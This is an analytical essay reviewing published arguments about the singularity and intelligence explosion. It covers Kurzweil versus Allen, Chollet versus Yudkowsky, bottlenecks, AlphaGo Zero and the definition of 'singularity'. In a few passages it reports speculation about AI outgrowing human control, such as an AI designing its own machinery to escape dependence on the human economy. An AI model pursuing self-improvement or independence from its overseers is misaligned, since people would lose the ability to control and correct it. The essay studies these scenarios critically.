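Allen and Greaves expected slow progress mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they typically need more specialised knowledge to go further, and they have to extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. This made the brain harder to understand as researchers learned more about it.

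They thought the brake would end one day, because the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics, so the complexity could not keep growing forever. For the foreseeable future, though, they expected the pace of research to depend on the brake and on the arrival of powerful new theories. They thought the same brake slowed AI research, so researchers could not escape it by avoiding neuroscience. They predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

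The brake is a claim about the difficulty of research, but the speed of research also depends on how fast researchers can work. Suppose people must pass through five stages to understand the brain well enough, the first takes ten years from 2011, and each stage is twice as hard as the one before. Suppose also that better microscopes, better computers and more colleagues make researchers faster. The table gives the finishing date for three invented rates of improvement.

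| Research speed at each stage, compared with the stage before | Length of each stage, compared with the stage before | Time for all five stages | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as fast | 20% shorter | 34 years | 2045 |
| Twice as fast | The same | 50 years | 2061 |
| One-third faster | 50% longer | 132 years | 2143 |

The complexity brake is equally strong in every row, yet one row reaches Kurzweil's date exactly and another misses it by about a century. Allen and Greaves could be right about how quickly the problem gets harder, and Kurzweil about how quickly the tools improve, and the date would still depend on the ratio between the two rates.

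### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine about a week later, in *Kurzweil Responds*. He began by complaining that Allen did not seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen's essay cited only Kurzweil's 2001 article on accelerating returns. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer critics of that article, who had already argued that software was not advancing and that the brain was too complicated.

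Kurzweil answered the objection that his law is not a physical law by arguing, in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, that most scientific laws are not physical laws in that sense either. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, emerge from the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. The pressure of a gas is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. He argued that the overall price and capacity of computing likewise follow a very regular path, although each technology project is unpredictable.

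Kurzweil's comparison with a gas shows that a process can be unpredictable in detail and predictable overall, but not that technology is such a process. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules and say when the derivation will fail. Kurzweil had no comparable theory of how inventors and investors behave, and they, unlike molecules, watch and imitate one another. The regular trend he cited was also a trend in hardware, and Allen and Greaves had not disputed that hardware had improved.

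Kurzweil thought the "work until they don't" objection confused a single technology with the longer trend. In the 1950s, engineers improved computers by making vacuum tubes smaller, until they could shrink them no further. As that limit approached, researchers put more effort into finding a replacement, and computing kept improving with transistors. The example shows that progress need not end with one kind of chip, but pressure to find a replacement does not guarantee that one exists. Allen and Greaves had named fields, such as nuclear fusion and cancer research, where discoveries came irregularly even though people had badly wanted breakthroughs for decades.

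On software, Kurzweil cited a report by the US president's science advisers about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of some 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is strong evidence against the view that software always lags behind hardware. But the researchers who achieved this speedup knew exactly what problem they were solving and could measure every gain. Allen and Greaves complained that nobody could yet describe the problem of general intelligence in such terms.

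He also considered their pessimism typical of scientists absorbed in the next obstacle. Halfway through the fifteen-year project to sequence the human genome, researchers had collected only 1 percent of it, and critics doubted that they would finish. Because the amount they could sequence doubled roughly every year, they needed only about seven more years. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the journalist John Horgan cited reports that the genome had not yet produced the expected wealth of medicines and may even have slowed drug companies down for a time by giving them too much information. The amount of data collected can double every year, but understanding the data took much longer, and that was the part of brain science that worried Allen and Greaves.

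Finally, Kurzweil said that Allen had misdescribed his plan as simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without knowing how it processes information. His plan was for researchers to study each type of neuron in detail, work out how groups of neurons connect, and use what they learned to design AI systems. He was looking for methods inspired by biology, and he noted that AI had made much of its progress with little insight into how the brain does similar things.

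This clarification helps Kurzweil answer the bird comparison but somewhat weakens his reply to the rest of the essay. If his plan depends on understanding how groups of neurons work, the date depends heavily on the speed of neuroscience and cannot be predicted from the price of computing alone. His remark that AI has progressed without brain science is more promising, because it suggests a way to build general AI without waiting for neuroscience, but he did not make it central to his case.

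Four years later, AI Impacts examined Allen's argument and judged that it gave too little support to evaluate its main claims, which were that neither brain science nor AI research was moving or accelerating fast enough to succeed by 2045. People with at least as much expertise as Allen disagreed with these claims, so AI Impacts treated them as open questions. Settling them would require comparable measures of how much each field had achieved and how fast it was going, because nobody can work out whether a field will succeed by a particular date knowing only that progress is slow and that there is far to go. Kurzweil had plenty of numbers, but the most precise ones measured computers and scanners, and he had no agreed measure of how much of the brain people understood.

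### Myers, Kurzweil and the size of the genome

Part of the exchange with Allen repeated a quarrel from the year before. In a talk at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, Kurzweil used the human genome to estimate how complicated the brain's design can be. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries two bits, which makes roughly 750 million bytes. Because much of this is repetition, Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of those concern the brain. That leaves 25 million bytes, which is smaller than many commercial programs.

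PZ Myers, a biologist with a widely read blog, responded to press reports of the talk by saying that Kurzweil did not understand the brain. According to Myers, the genome codes for proteins and helps control when cells make them, but it does not contain the brain's design. The brain takes shape as cells interact with one another and with their surroundings, and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Someone who had only the whole genome sequence could not work out what the brain would look like.

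Kurzweil replied that Myers had relied on inaccurate reports. He had predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He expected this understanding to come from studies of neurons and their connections, not from the genome, which he had mentioned only to show that the amount of design information is limited.

Kurzweil used the same argument against Allen in 2011. He took Allen to be saying that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. In *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he called that impossible because it would require hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, and the genome holds only tens of millions. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so most of its wiring must repeat. He believed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about a billion similar pattern recognisers. The blogger warned him not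 to treat the cerebrum, which includes the cortex, as if it were as simple as the cerebellum, a more uniform structure at the back of the brain.

Myers and Kurzweil were largely answering different questions. Myers was right that the genome cannot be read as a blueprint, because a developing embryo also relies on the cell's machinery and on the chemistry that folds proteins. Kurzweil's count of bytes includes neither. But Kurzweil was also right that the genome is probably too small to specify each of the brain's 100 trillion connections separately.

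But a short design can still be very hard to find. A file of 25 million bytes contains 200 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of that length, and knowing the length hardly helps anyone find the right one. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits in a book, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to discover it. So even if Kurzweil's estimate is right, it doesn't support a date in the 2020s.

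In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil admitted that experience adds a great deal of information to the brain beyond what the genome supplies, but noted that AI systems can learn too. If so, engineers would need to find a fairly compact system that can learn what an adult knows, rather than write it all down themselves. That problem is still unsolved, but it may be much smaller than explaining the adult brain circuit by circuit.

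### What a missing method implies

The critics were right that nobody had said how to build general AI. Neither Chalmers nor Brown offered a method, and Kurzweil's research programme had not yet produced its most important results.

This gap weakens Kurzweil's argument more than Chalmers's. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, so he needed his programme to succeed on time, and the critics gave good reasons to doubt his timetable. Chalmers needed only the claim that people would find some method within centuries. An argument that general AI is possible, together with the fact that many people are trying to build it, gives that claim some support even without explaining how to build it.

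In the comments below *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky objected to the further conclusion that general AI was far away. He agreed that nobody could use the trend in computer chips to predict when AI would arrive, because the date depended on research breakthroughs. But he accused Aaronson of confusing "ignorance of AI's key" with knowledge that AI was difficult and distant. People know how stars form from hydrogen, so they can be confident that there is no clever shortcut to making one, but they had no such knowledge about AI. A problem feels very hard to anyone who does not know the solution, whether the solution is five years away or five hundred. According to Yudkowsky, powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved.

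His examples are one-sided, since he chose two technologies that worked. Fusion power also looked decades away in the 1950s, and it still did when he wrote. This strengthens his main point that how distant a technology feels is poor evidence, in either direction, of when it will arrive. Someone who accepts that point should give some probability to general AI arriving early and some to it arriving very late. That rules out both Kurzweil's confidence in 2029 and any firm belief that it will take centuries.

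Another commenter, Michael Vassar, questioned Aaronson's picture of a slog lasting centuries or millennia. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached by steady progress over centuries, and essentially none over millennia. This is a reasonable doubt about long, steady progress, but it does not exclude a long period of little progress followed by a sudden breakthrough, and Aaronson had allowed for surprises.

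Allen and Greaves held that people could not create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of thought. If that is true, the state of brain science limits AI, and evidence that brain science moves slowly is also evidence that general AI is far off. Most of their forecast depends on this premise, which they asserted more than they argued for.

Some technologies were built before anyone could explain how they worked, while others depended on a scientific discovery. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work a heat engine can do. Farmers bred better cattle long before anyone had heard of genes. But nobody built a nuclear reactor until physicists had discovered fission. Trial and error works well when a crude version is already useful and people can tell whether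 a change has improved it. Engineers could test a learning program by checking whether it does better at its tasks, even if they could not explain its answers, but half of a brain scan would be harder to test.

Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half, while Allen and Greaves expected people in 2100 to still be wondering whether the singularity was near. Neither side based its forecast on a measured rate of progress. The forecasts will not be settled until the end of the century, but the premise that understanding must come first could be proved wrong much sooner. If engineers built general AI by training a system whose workings they could not explain, as the makers of large language models later set out to do, slow progress in brain science would no longer be a reason to expect a long wait.

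## The objection that intelligence cannot be raised on its own

Good and Chalmers expected a general AI, once built, to design a better one, which would design a better one still. François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the popular neural-network library Keras, disagreed in his November 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence comes from a brain working with a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone soon stops making much difference.

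Yudkowsky replied on 6 December 2017 in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published on its website. He quoted the essay passage by passage and answered each one. He argued only that Chollet had failed to rule out an explosion, not that one would happen. Chollet had the harder task because he had claimed in his title that an explosion was impossible.

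Chollet gave several reasons for his doubts, which many machine-learning researchers shared. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace's team described an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and asked how likely it was to be "broadly correct". Twelve percent of respondents said "quite likely", 17 percent "likely", 21 percent "about even", 24 percent "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely", so half thought it was probably wrong. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the median answer was "about even". These results show how divided the field was, but not the reasons for respondents' views.

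### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet wrote that the "no free lunch" theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of this theorem in 1997. It implies that if every possible problem counts equally, no problem-solving method does better on average than blind guessing.

Three coin flips illustrate why. There are eight possible sequences of heads and tails. For any first two flips, one sequence continues with heads and another with tails, so any rule that predicts the third flip from the first two is right in exactly four of the eight sequences.

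Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it had no bearing on AI, because some sequences are more likely than others in the real world. Someone who gave every sequence of coin flips the same probability would still offer even odds on the next flip after a thousand heads in a row. Most people would expect another head, and they would usually be right.

He illustrated the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting flips of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. Before any flips, that is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3. The rule contains no information about which way the coin leans, but its predictions soon come to reflect the coin's bias.

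Yudkowsky compared this rule with others that are more or less general:

| Predictor | Where it does well | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Always give heads a 73 percent chance | Coins that land heads 73 percent of the time | Coins with a very different bias |
| Laplace's rule | Coins with any fixed bias, after enough flips | Patterns in the order of flips, such as HTTHTTHTT |
| A person | Fixed biases and simple repeating patterns | Patterns too complicated for people to notice |
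| Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that favours simple explanations | Any sequence that a fairly short computer program could produce | No real computer can carry it out |

The general rule does almost as well as the specialised one here. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, Laplace's rule will probably give around three-quarters within a dozen flips and be close to 73 percent after a couple of hundred. The specialised rule is better only at the start, and it stays wrong if the coin turns out to have a different bias.

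Yudkowsky has the better argument here. Aaronson, who doubted that general AI would come soon, also dismissed Chollet's use of the theorem, calling it "not a promising sign". The theorem does not rule out a machine that is better than people at real-world problems, including the design of AI. An intelligence explosion requires only that, not a machine that can solve every conceivable problem.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale along which machines could advance. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues similarly that AI is likely to combine superhuman performance in some fields with errors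 that few people would make.

This objection does not apply to the second version of Chalmers's argument, which concerns a single capacity such as programming ability, because a machine could be very bad at most things and still design better AI. Kelly's point is a stronger objection to the step that Chalmers had left open, in which an explosion in one ability brings other abilities with it.

In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet made a milder claim than in his earlier essay. He said that all intelligent systems have some generality but that each specialises in one category of problems, and that human intelligence specialises in human life. People learn languages easily, but they have little working memory and find it hard to plan even five or ten years ahead. This is a reasonable description of people, but it gives little support to doubts that machines could surpass them,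 since a machine with more working memory and a longer planning horizon would be more general in these respects.

### Bodies, childhoods and tools

Chollet next argued that a brain cannot do much without the body and upbringing that suit it. He imagined a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus, and doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. Human brains have built-in expectations of hands that grasp and eyes on a moving head. He also cited feral children, who grow up outside human society and, he said, can no longer learn language when they return. He concluded that tuning the brain alone will not raise intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up a conveyor belt will not raise a factory's output.

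Yudkowsky replied that human brains had not evolved to cope with such conditions. The visual cortex, for example, does not develop properly without light in childhood, but our ancestors always had light. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, people would probably have evolved brains that could develop without it. He argued that a brain's failure to develop in strange surroundings therefore does not show how much of its ability normally comes from its environment. He also expected that people could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a control console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

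Another reason feral children are weak evidence is that there are few well-documented cases, and many of the children had suffered severe neglect, which could have damaged them in other ways. Chollet himself described the evidence as relatively scarce.

Both men agreed that a mind needs experience. They disagreed about whether it needs so much that learning would always be slow, and Chollet gave no estimate. An AI might need three days or three decades to learn to control an octopus's body. Only the longer time would do much to prevent an explosion, and Chollet's examples give no reason to think it more likely than the shorter one.

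His argument about tools was stronger than his argument about bodies. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said that much of human intelligence lies outside the skull, in notes, books, computer programs and other people. The Swedish researchers Jebari and Lundborg (2018) turned this idea into an argument about the speed of AI progress in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They distinguished "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, although human intelligence has changed little. A Roman engineer may have been as intelligent as a modern one but could not have built a radio.

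Jebari and Lundborg added that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They inferred that if machines overtook people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged, giving human organisations a chance to keep control. The distinction between techne and intelligence is useful because it explains how people with the same brains could become so much more powerful over 10,000 years. The inference about speed is less secure, because machines might cross even a wide range quickly, and a machine that starts with access to the internet does not have to repeat the history that produced human techne.

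Large language models have since given each side some support. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Chollet's view that civilisation holds much of what makes people capable. But they do so without a body or a childhood, and engineers can copy a trained model far faster than anyone can raise and educate a child.

### Very clever people and chimpanzees

Chollet wrote that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone considered unsolvable and would take over the world. In practice, most of them lead fairly ordinary lives. He later used Albert Einstein as an example, attributing his achievements to a genius meeting a big problem at the right time. Otherwise, Einstein might have remained a patent clerk, and Chollet suspected that many people of similar ability are in that position today.

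MIRI quotes Aaronson's answer to the claim about unsolvable problems: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These examples are a fair reply to the word "unsolvable", but they do little to show that intelligence is enough to take over the world. Isaac Newton's most powerful position was running the Royal Mint, and none of the three men came close to taking over the world.

Later that month, Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, discussed Chollet's essay in a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He had expected to dislike the essay but agreed with parts of it, including that individuals who changed the course of history typically did not do so through intelligence alone. As a counterexample to the power of raw intelligence, he mentioned William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor office jobs.

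Yudkowsky's main reply was that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the size of other people's, nor did it run 10,000 times as fast. He also could not have had a complicated new mental mechanism that others lacked, because complex mechanisms tend to be common to a whole species. If a mechanism needs ten independently inherited genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024) will have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination strongly.

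Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor predictor of who scores most, because nearly all of them are tall. It would be a mistake to conclude that height does not matter, since a team of much shorter people would be at a disadvantage. Chollet made a similar mistake if he meant to infer what a vastly more capable mind could do from differences among people.

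Yudkowsky preferred to compare people with chimpanzees. Even the most intelligent chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from this that people would not walk on the Moon. He thought anyone who argues that superhuman intelligence would bring little extra power should explain why the same argument does not apply to people and chimpanzees.

This comparison is enough to refute Chollet's general claim, but it supports an explosion less than Yudkowsky suggested. People differ from chimpanzees in language and accumulated culture as well as in individual brainpower. Chollet had pointed out that a clever person raised in the jungle is only "a hairless ape". The gap between the species shows what brains and culture can do together, since a lone human without language or tools would not get to the Moon either, and a chimpanzee could not learn from a library.

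The historical and biological comparisons also differ in what changed. Over the past 10,000 years, human brains stayed roughly the same while tools improved, and people became far more powerful. Between chimpanzees and people, the brain changed first, and the ability to accumulate tools came with it. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a much better brain arrived in a world that already had computers, laboratories and the internet. Yudkowsky expected such a brain to use these tools far better than people do. That is plausible, but he inferred it from the size of the gap between chimpanzees and people and had no example of a mind above the human level.

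### Civilisation and AlphaGo Zero

Chollet accepted that systems can improve themselves and argued that civilisation already does. No individual could build an AI from nothing, but billions of people, working over many generations with books, mathematics and computers, might eventually build one that exceeds a single person. Such an AI would be no more able than a single person to create something greater than itself. It would contribute to civilisation, which would use it to build the next AI. In his view, this recursive self-improvement has been under way for a long time, and better brains will not fundamentally change it.

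Yudkowsky spelled out the premise this argument needs, which is that no single system can get much further alone on a problem that human civilisation has worked hard on. Deep Blue's 1997 victory had already shown that this is false for chess. Anyone who thinks it is true for AI design needs to explain why AI design is different.

His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described in October 2017. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had begun by learning from a large collection of human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and played against itself. It made random moves at first, but after three days it was far stronger than any human player. People had been developing the theory of Go for more than 2,000 years, and even the most talented person could not have reinvented it alone and then beaten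 the champions. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not surpass human knowledge of how to do science in the same way.

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against Chollet's premise and also weakens Jebari and Lundborg's inference, because the program went from beginner to champion in three days. But two features of the example limit how widely it applies.

- AlphaGo Zero improved at Go and not at designing Go programs. DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning method, and the program never changed it. Yudkowsky said that Go ability had risen quickly without anything he would consider a self-improving AI, so he was using the example to show how quickly a skill can grow, not to show that Good's loop works.
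- Go has exact rules and a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in those three days, or about nineteen a second, and learned the result of each one immediately. A medical researcher who needs to know whether a drug prolongs life may wait ten years for one result.

The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) uses the second point to explain why AI has done best in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Work on curing cancer, by contrast, produces slow and messy results. AI research falls between these extremes. Researchers can test a change to a small model within hours, but may have to wait weeks or months to see whether it also improves a very large one.

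Yudkowsky also questioned how well people combine their intelligence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed each move in an online forum with help from four strong young players. Thousands of brains were not thousands of times as good as one, which Yudkowsky blamed on the slowness of human speech. If so, a single well-connected machine might need far less computing power than all the brains it replaces. But the game is a single case, and most of the crowd played far worse than Kasparov, so it is better evidence about chess by committee than about science, in which people can divide a problem and work on different parts.

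Barak took a position between the two men. He thought that simulating a large population of even average people at high speed would accelerate scientific discovery. He also disagreed with Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace, because quantum physics has helped people build computers and computers now help them do physics. But he agreed with Chollet that progress comes from people using better tools to build better tools, and he expected further acceleration to come from this rather than from simulated geniuses.

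A loop of self-improvement that already exists in civilisation may also run at a different speed in an AI. Yudkowsky compared Chollet's reasoning to telling people not to worry about an exploding star because they have already lived with hydrogen bombs. Both release energy by fusion, but they differ so much in scale that experience with one is poor preparation for the other. Calling both civilisation and a self-improving AI "recursive" does not establish whether they run at similar speeds, so the dispute is about what limits the speed.

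### Bottlenecks

Chollet's best argument is that when one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold the system back. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, an excerpt from the 2019 interview, he imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating more. In theory its speed would grow without limit, but in air, friction would limit it. In a vacuum, the device would run into some other limit, and ultimately the speed of light.

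Chollet thought that science has the same problem, and that its output grows only linearly although its resources grow exponentially. He named several sources of friction. He said that researchers spend more time keeping up with one another as their numbers grow, that newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, and that new experiments need far more expensive equipment because the easy ones have been done. He called this an intuition and said he was not trying to prove it, so his claim was much more modest than "impossibility".

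These kinds of friction would affect AI systems to very different degrees. The years of education would largely disappear because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a machine can pass its knowledge to its copies, while people have to start again with each newborn child. Communication would probably become faster but would still take time. The cost of equipment would remain, since a particle accelerator costs the same to build whether a person or a machine designed it.

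Chollet also weakened his own comparison with science by suggesting that society adjusts the resources it gives to science to keep progress linear, because people expect it to be. If he was right, steady progress partly reflects how much people choose to spend. A group of AI systems with other goals, or a company racing its rivals, might spend more and progress faster.

The essay also claimed, even more boldly, that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment about AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast as normal, in a virtual world where they have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI might progress only 50 times as fast, but he could not believe that it would progress no faster at all.

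A simple calculation shows what his guess requires. Suppose that thinking takes up a fixed share of the time needed for AI research, and that everything else, such as waiting for computers to finish an experiment, takes as long as before. Making thought 1,000 times as fast would then have the following effect:

| Share of research time spent thinking | Speed-up of the research as a whole |
|---|---|
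| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 98 percent | 48 times |
| 99.9 percent | 500 times |

So a fiftyfold gain requires either that researchers spend about 98 percent of their time thinking, or that faster thinkers find ways to shorten the rest of the work. Yudkowsky expected them to shorten it by running smaller experiments that finish sooner. He also guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's research by a factor of five at most. If the factor were close to five, researchers would be spending about 80 percent of their time waiting for computers, and faster thought alone would make progress only about 25 percent faster. How much an explosion could achieve therefore depends heavily on whether better thinking can replace computing power, which neither man had measured.

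Chollet had written that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period, and that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky cited the world economy as evidence that bottlenecks need not stop growth. Its output has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, because people found substitutes whenever something became scarce.

This refutes Chollet's general statement, but exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky had earlier called such growth "combustion". For an explosion, the machine must remove bottlenecks much faster than people have.

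Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that could work out which molecules fold into any desired shape could design its own biological machinery, and might then no longer need most of the human economy. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of the related problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The software removed a bottleneck, but it could not have done so without decades of slow laboratory work, in which biologists determined the roughly 170,000 protein structures it learned from. Designers of new proteins still have to make them and test whether they work.

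The Manhattan Project, whose hundreds of geniuses Chalmers had cited, illustrates the same point on a larger scale. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose figures The Korea Times reports, calculated that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Another 80 percent paid for plants that produced uranium and plutonium. If a machine had done all the work of Los Alamos instantly and for free, the United States would have saved about $80 million but would still have needed the uranium and plutonium.

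Cost is an imperfect guide to importance, though. There would have been no bomb without the work that the 4 percent paid for, and designing the plants also took a good deal of thought. A more intelligent designer might have found a cheaper way to produce the material. The example supports Chollet's view that intelligence needs industry, but it doesn't show how much industry a much better designer would need.

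Even if bottlenecks eventually stop an intelligence explosion, it could go very far first. Yudkowsky agreed that the laws of physics limit every mind and every kind of growth, but he pointed out that an exploding star also has a finite temperature, and no one could survive it in a fireproof suit. Chollet's accelerating device would reach a top speed, but the danger to anyone standing in front of it would depend on whether that speed was 20 miles per hour or 20,000.

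The bottleneck argument has lasted better than the no-free-lunch argument. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a version of it in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He argues that a runaway requires AI systems to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop to lose no efficiency to friction. Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, which Chollet's essay had treated as unimportant. He still expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect, but fast enough to destabilise society within a few years. That combination is hard to find in the 2017 debate, when both sides tended to treat a world without an explosion as fairly safe.

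### Chollet's later views

Chollet now works on general AI himself. According to the technology news site The Decoder's report on a talk he gave in 2025, his new laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that can handle entirely new tasks with little extra training, improve itself through experience and speed up science. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of a March 2026 interview, reports that he expects general AI by about 2030. It also says he aims for systems that keep improving without human involvement, although automated summaries are unreliable for exact wording.

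These aims contradict his earlier position less than they may seem to. In 2019 he had said that recursive self-improvement is real and denied only that it typically leads to an explosion. His vocabulary has changed more. In 2017 he wrote that general intelligence does not exist. But at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games he designed as a test for AI, he told Fast Company Middle East (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*) that "a human is generally intelligent". He meant that people can combine what they know on the spot to deal with something new. A person can do that without being able to solve every conceivable problem, which is essentially what Yudkowsky had said about the no-free-lunch theorem.

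Chollet has also given a different reason to doubt that intelligence can grow without limit. He now describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a system turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. Such a ratio has a maximum, and he thinks the best human minds are already fairly close to it.

If this is right, it limits only gains in efficiency. A solar panel that converts 90 percent of sunlight into electricity can never become more than about 11 percent more efficient, but its owner can still produce far more electricity by buying more panels. Chollet also has not measured how close people are to the maximum, and Chalmers had already given a reason to doubt that evolution has reached it.

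Chollet recognises that machines will have other advantages, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. This is convincing for memory, since anyone can look up a fact or keep notes, but much less so for speed. A computer can finish a calculation in a millisecond, but a person needs several seconds to read the answer and perhaps a day to decide what to try next. An AI system that also made those decisions would not have to wait for a person.

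## The objection that the word "singularity" explains nothing

Some critics doubted that the singularity's defenders had made a claim definite enough to refute. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, wrote on his blog in 2011 that the singularity was incoherent and "basically a religious idea". He accepted a modest version of the feedback loop, in which computers help people design better computers, as they had since the first compilers and circuit-design programs. He thought such growth might look exponential, or even faster, for a time, but he saw nothing "singular" in it.

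Szabo noted that some people define the singularity as a point past which nobody can predict what will happen. By that definition, he argued, the stock market is already "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is much of the weather. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had called the singularity a period rather than a point, and Szabo asked why, in that case, it should be called a singularity. The same question applies to Kurzweil, who called it a "period of tremendous change" in *Reinventing humanity* (2006).

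### Degrees of unpredictability

One of Szabo's readers objected that people who cannot predict next week's share prices or weather still have a general idea of what the world will be like, but would have no such idea of the world after a singularity. Szabo answered that people in the 1440s had not foreseen a society in which most people could read, and people in the early 1950s had not foreseen the sexual revolution. He saw no reason to call either change a singularity, though both were large and surprising. Another reader later objected that people can predict a good deal even about markets and the weather. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and climate scientists who disagree about whether the world will warm by one degree or five can still rule out a million. This reader thought nobody could predict even whether human beings would exist after a singularity.

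In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen had suggested a way to make this dispute more precise. He wrote that predicting an event means giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could give Clinton a very high probability. By that standard the stock market is partly predictable. Nielsen thought a world with superhuman machines would be too, because the machines would still have to obey the laws of physics. Szabo's comparison therefore doesn't prove Vinge wrong, though it shows that "unpredictable" means little until someone says which things will become harder to predict, and by how much.

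Nielsen was taking part in an attempt to examine Vinge's concept critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity had ranged too widely for anyone to do this. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on a mailing list. Hanson's own comment attacked Vinge's idea of an "opaque wall" across the future. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they cannot grasp abstract ideas at all, whereas people can, and could probably follow a good explanation of a very different mind. He expected the view of the future to fade gradually into fog, as it always has.

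Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims, that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technology advanced for another few years, and that the resulting progress would be harder to understand than any earlier advance. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" in a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted, and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson had already complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that complaint and did not see the problem.

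### Why an exponential curve has no knee

Kurzweil's version of the singularity depends mainly on the shape of an exponential curve. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots upwards. Kurzweil called the bend the "knee" and thought several technologies were approaching it. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, objected in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that exponential curves do not have knees, because the bend moves whenever someone changes the vertical scale.

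Suppose a quantity starts at 1 on day 0 and doubles every day. Three people chart it on different days.

| Last day on the chart | Value on that day | Value five days earlier | Earlier value as a share of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1 percent |
| Day 20 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 | 3.1 percent |
| Day 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 33,554,432 | 3.1 percent |

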